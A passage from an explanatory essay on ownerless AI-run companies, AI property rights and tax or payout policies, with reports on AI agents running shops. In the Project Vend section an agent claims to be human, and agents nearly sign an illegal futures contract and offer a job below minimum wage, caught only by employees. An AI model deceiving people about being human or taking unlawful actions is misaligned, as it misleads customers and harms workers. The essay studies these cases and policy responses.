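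An ownerless entity doesn't need to be good at business to grow like this, as long as the law lets it own property and nobody can make it pay anything out. The monks mostly lived off rents, and a simple program could buy shares in thousands of ordinary companies and use the dividends to buy more.

The table suggests how much time a legislature would have to reverse course. While the ownerless share was near 1%, forcing the ownerless entities to sell their assets would hardly disturb markets. At 50%, those entities might own many people's homes and employers, and have lent money to those people's governments.

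### The case for letting AIs own things

*AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, a second article by Salib and Goldstein, extends their argument from safety to prosperity. It again starts from the trade between AIs and people that they expect to keep the peace. An AI with goals of its own would have a reason to look for the work customers valued most if it could keep the pay. If that made the economy ten times as large and people's share of income fell to half, people would still have five times as much income as before.

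The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that people should care less about whether machines share their values than about whether machines and people live under the same laws. Like Guive Assadi, he expects machines to respect human property to protect their own, so people could live off their investments. Retired people already do this, and workers don't confiscate their savings.

But retired people also have votes, and the workers are often their children. The American settlers and English landowners are counterexamples to Hanson's argument as much as to Assadi's.

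A shared law could also change without anybody breaking it. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to help draft and interpret legislation. Suppose legislators who had received campaign money from ownerless companies put a heavy tax on land that produced less than it could. Families with gardens would have to sell to whoever could use the land most profitably, even though the law treated everyone equally.

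The larger weakness in the optimists' case is that it works best for people who already own something. Someone with no savings whose only income comes from answering emails would gain little from secure property rights. She would need a share of the income from machines, which neither trade nor property law would give her.

### How well agents run a shop

The income from AI-run businesses is so far mostly hypothetical. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents, had an agent based on Anthropic's Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent lost money in the first trial, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). Employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost, and at one point it claimed to be human.

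For the second trial, Anthropic used newer models, showed the agent what it had paid for its stock, and made it check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. A second agent, which acted as chief executive, was less useful. It approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused.

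The agents were also about to agree to a contract for onions at a fixed future price until an employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts. Another employee intervened when an agent offered someone a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. A memberless company might have had nobody to stop either mistake.

Andon Labs has since opened ordinary shops and cafés, which Fortune (2026) describes as having no human decision-makers, though people do the physical work. The best known is the San Francisco shop that the agent Luna runs. Luna started with $100,000 and had just over $60,000 left after five months, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). The shop had taken in about $20,000, and the fees for the AI came to about the same amount. (Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* put the loss at $62,000 after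 four months, but it may have confused the money lost with the money left.)

The real losses are probably larger. If the sales revenue went back into the budget, Luna had spent about $60,000. Five months' rent at $7,500 a month and the AI fees would account for $57,500. The remaining $2,500 couldn't have paid for stock and three employees' wages, so Andon Labs presumably covered some costs itself.

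Luna, an AI store manager, charged $48 for a book that normally costs $25. It approved every request for time off, even when that left nobody to open the shop. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna eventually dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, after forgetting the attendance policy it had written. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) adds that Andon Labs had prompted Luna to look for the policy, and that the company's staff reviewed the dismissal before carrying it out, so humans also took part in the decision.

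Andon Labs also owns the shop through a subsidiary and formally employs the staff, according to News Anyway. Any profit Luna makes will belong to the company's human owners, who can close the shop whenever they like.

Andon Labs' café in Stockholm is doing no better. Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026) reported on 12 November that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, running Mona, the agent in charge, cost at least as much as the café took in. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026) explains that Mona stopped ordering pastries and other fresh food in the summer because some of it was going to waste. That left a packaged chocolate ball as the only thing to eat, and lunchtime customers walked out.

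A handful of shops that one startup helped set up is too little evidence to judge what agents can do. Many new shops and cafés with human managers lose money too, and the office shop went from steady losses to mostly profitable weeks within months. Training may also explain some of the failures. Anthropic suspects that training the models to be helpful made them act like friends instead of traders. Lukas Petersson, who co-founded Andon Labs, says more ruthless models made more money in tests, according to etailment. A developer who cared only about profit could train models to be more ruthless.

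For now, a memberless version of Luna's shop would go bankrupt before it accumulated anything. The shop was losing about $8,000 a month, so its remaining $60,000 would last seven or eight months. An ownerless fund that only bought shares wouldn't have this problem.

### Taxes, payouts and public ownership

If wages did fall to a tiny share of income, most people would need another source. Restrepo suggests paying a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing out what it earns. Kulveit and colleagues propose progressive taxes on revenue from AI and limits on what AIs can own. They also want official statistics to separate AI's share of GDP from those of labour and capital. Otherwise the profits of a company with no members would look like any other return on capital, as though they went to a person.

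In the wealth illustration, a 40% tax on the returns of ownerless entities would keep their share of wealth at 1%. The required rate doesn't depend on the size of the return, because it equals the proportion of returns that people choose to spend. With a lower rate, the entities' share would still grow, but more slowly.

A payout rule could do the same without sending the money through the government. US private foundations, which also have no owners, generally have to pay out about 5% of their assets a year. If ownerless companies had to do this and earned 10%, they would grow at 5% a year while people's wealth grew at 6%, so the companies' share would slowly shrink. If they earned 30%, they would grow at 25% and people's wealth at 18%, and they would have to pay out 12% to hold their share steady. The rule would have to require the money to go to people, because otherwise two ownerless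 companies could satisfy it by paying each other.

Public ownership would go further by giving the residual claim to the state. A statute could make a public fund the new member of any LLC that lost its last member. The fund could then collect the $100,000 a year from the second kettle shop, replace its agent, or close it and keep what was left. Unlike a tax, this would settle who gets the surplus when an ownerless company winds up. But a fund with 50,000 shops and a staff of twenty would be a passive owner, and the agents would run the shops much as before.

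Kulveit and colleagues warn that relying on the state only moves the problem, because people would depend on the government for income while the government would no longer depend on them for taxes. A government that paid everyone $2,000 a month could threaten to cut off its critics, who couldn't threaten to stop working in return. Giving each citizen shares in the fund would protect them better than a monthly payment, because the government would have to confiscate property to punish anyone. But if people could sell their shares, some would do so in a bad year and have nothing afterwards.

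Kulveit and colleagues expect taxes and limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps. The more these measures reduce output, the more reason companies have to evade them, and countries that adopt them may fall behind those that don't. This is a serious objection to keeping people in jobs that machines do better, but it applies much less to requiring every company to have a human owner. The same agent could run the same shop for Ines, and customers would get the same kettles at about the same price. Little would be lost except the services that founders want to run at cost, and those could continue as charities with human directors.

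That could change if Salib and Goldstein are right that AIs with goals of their own will cooperate only if they have something to lose. Such an AI might work well for itself but badly for Ines, or even against her. Countries that required human owners would then produce less and perhaps be less safe, which would give them a reason to drop the requirement.
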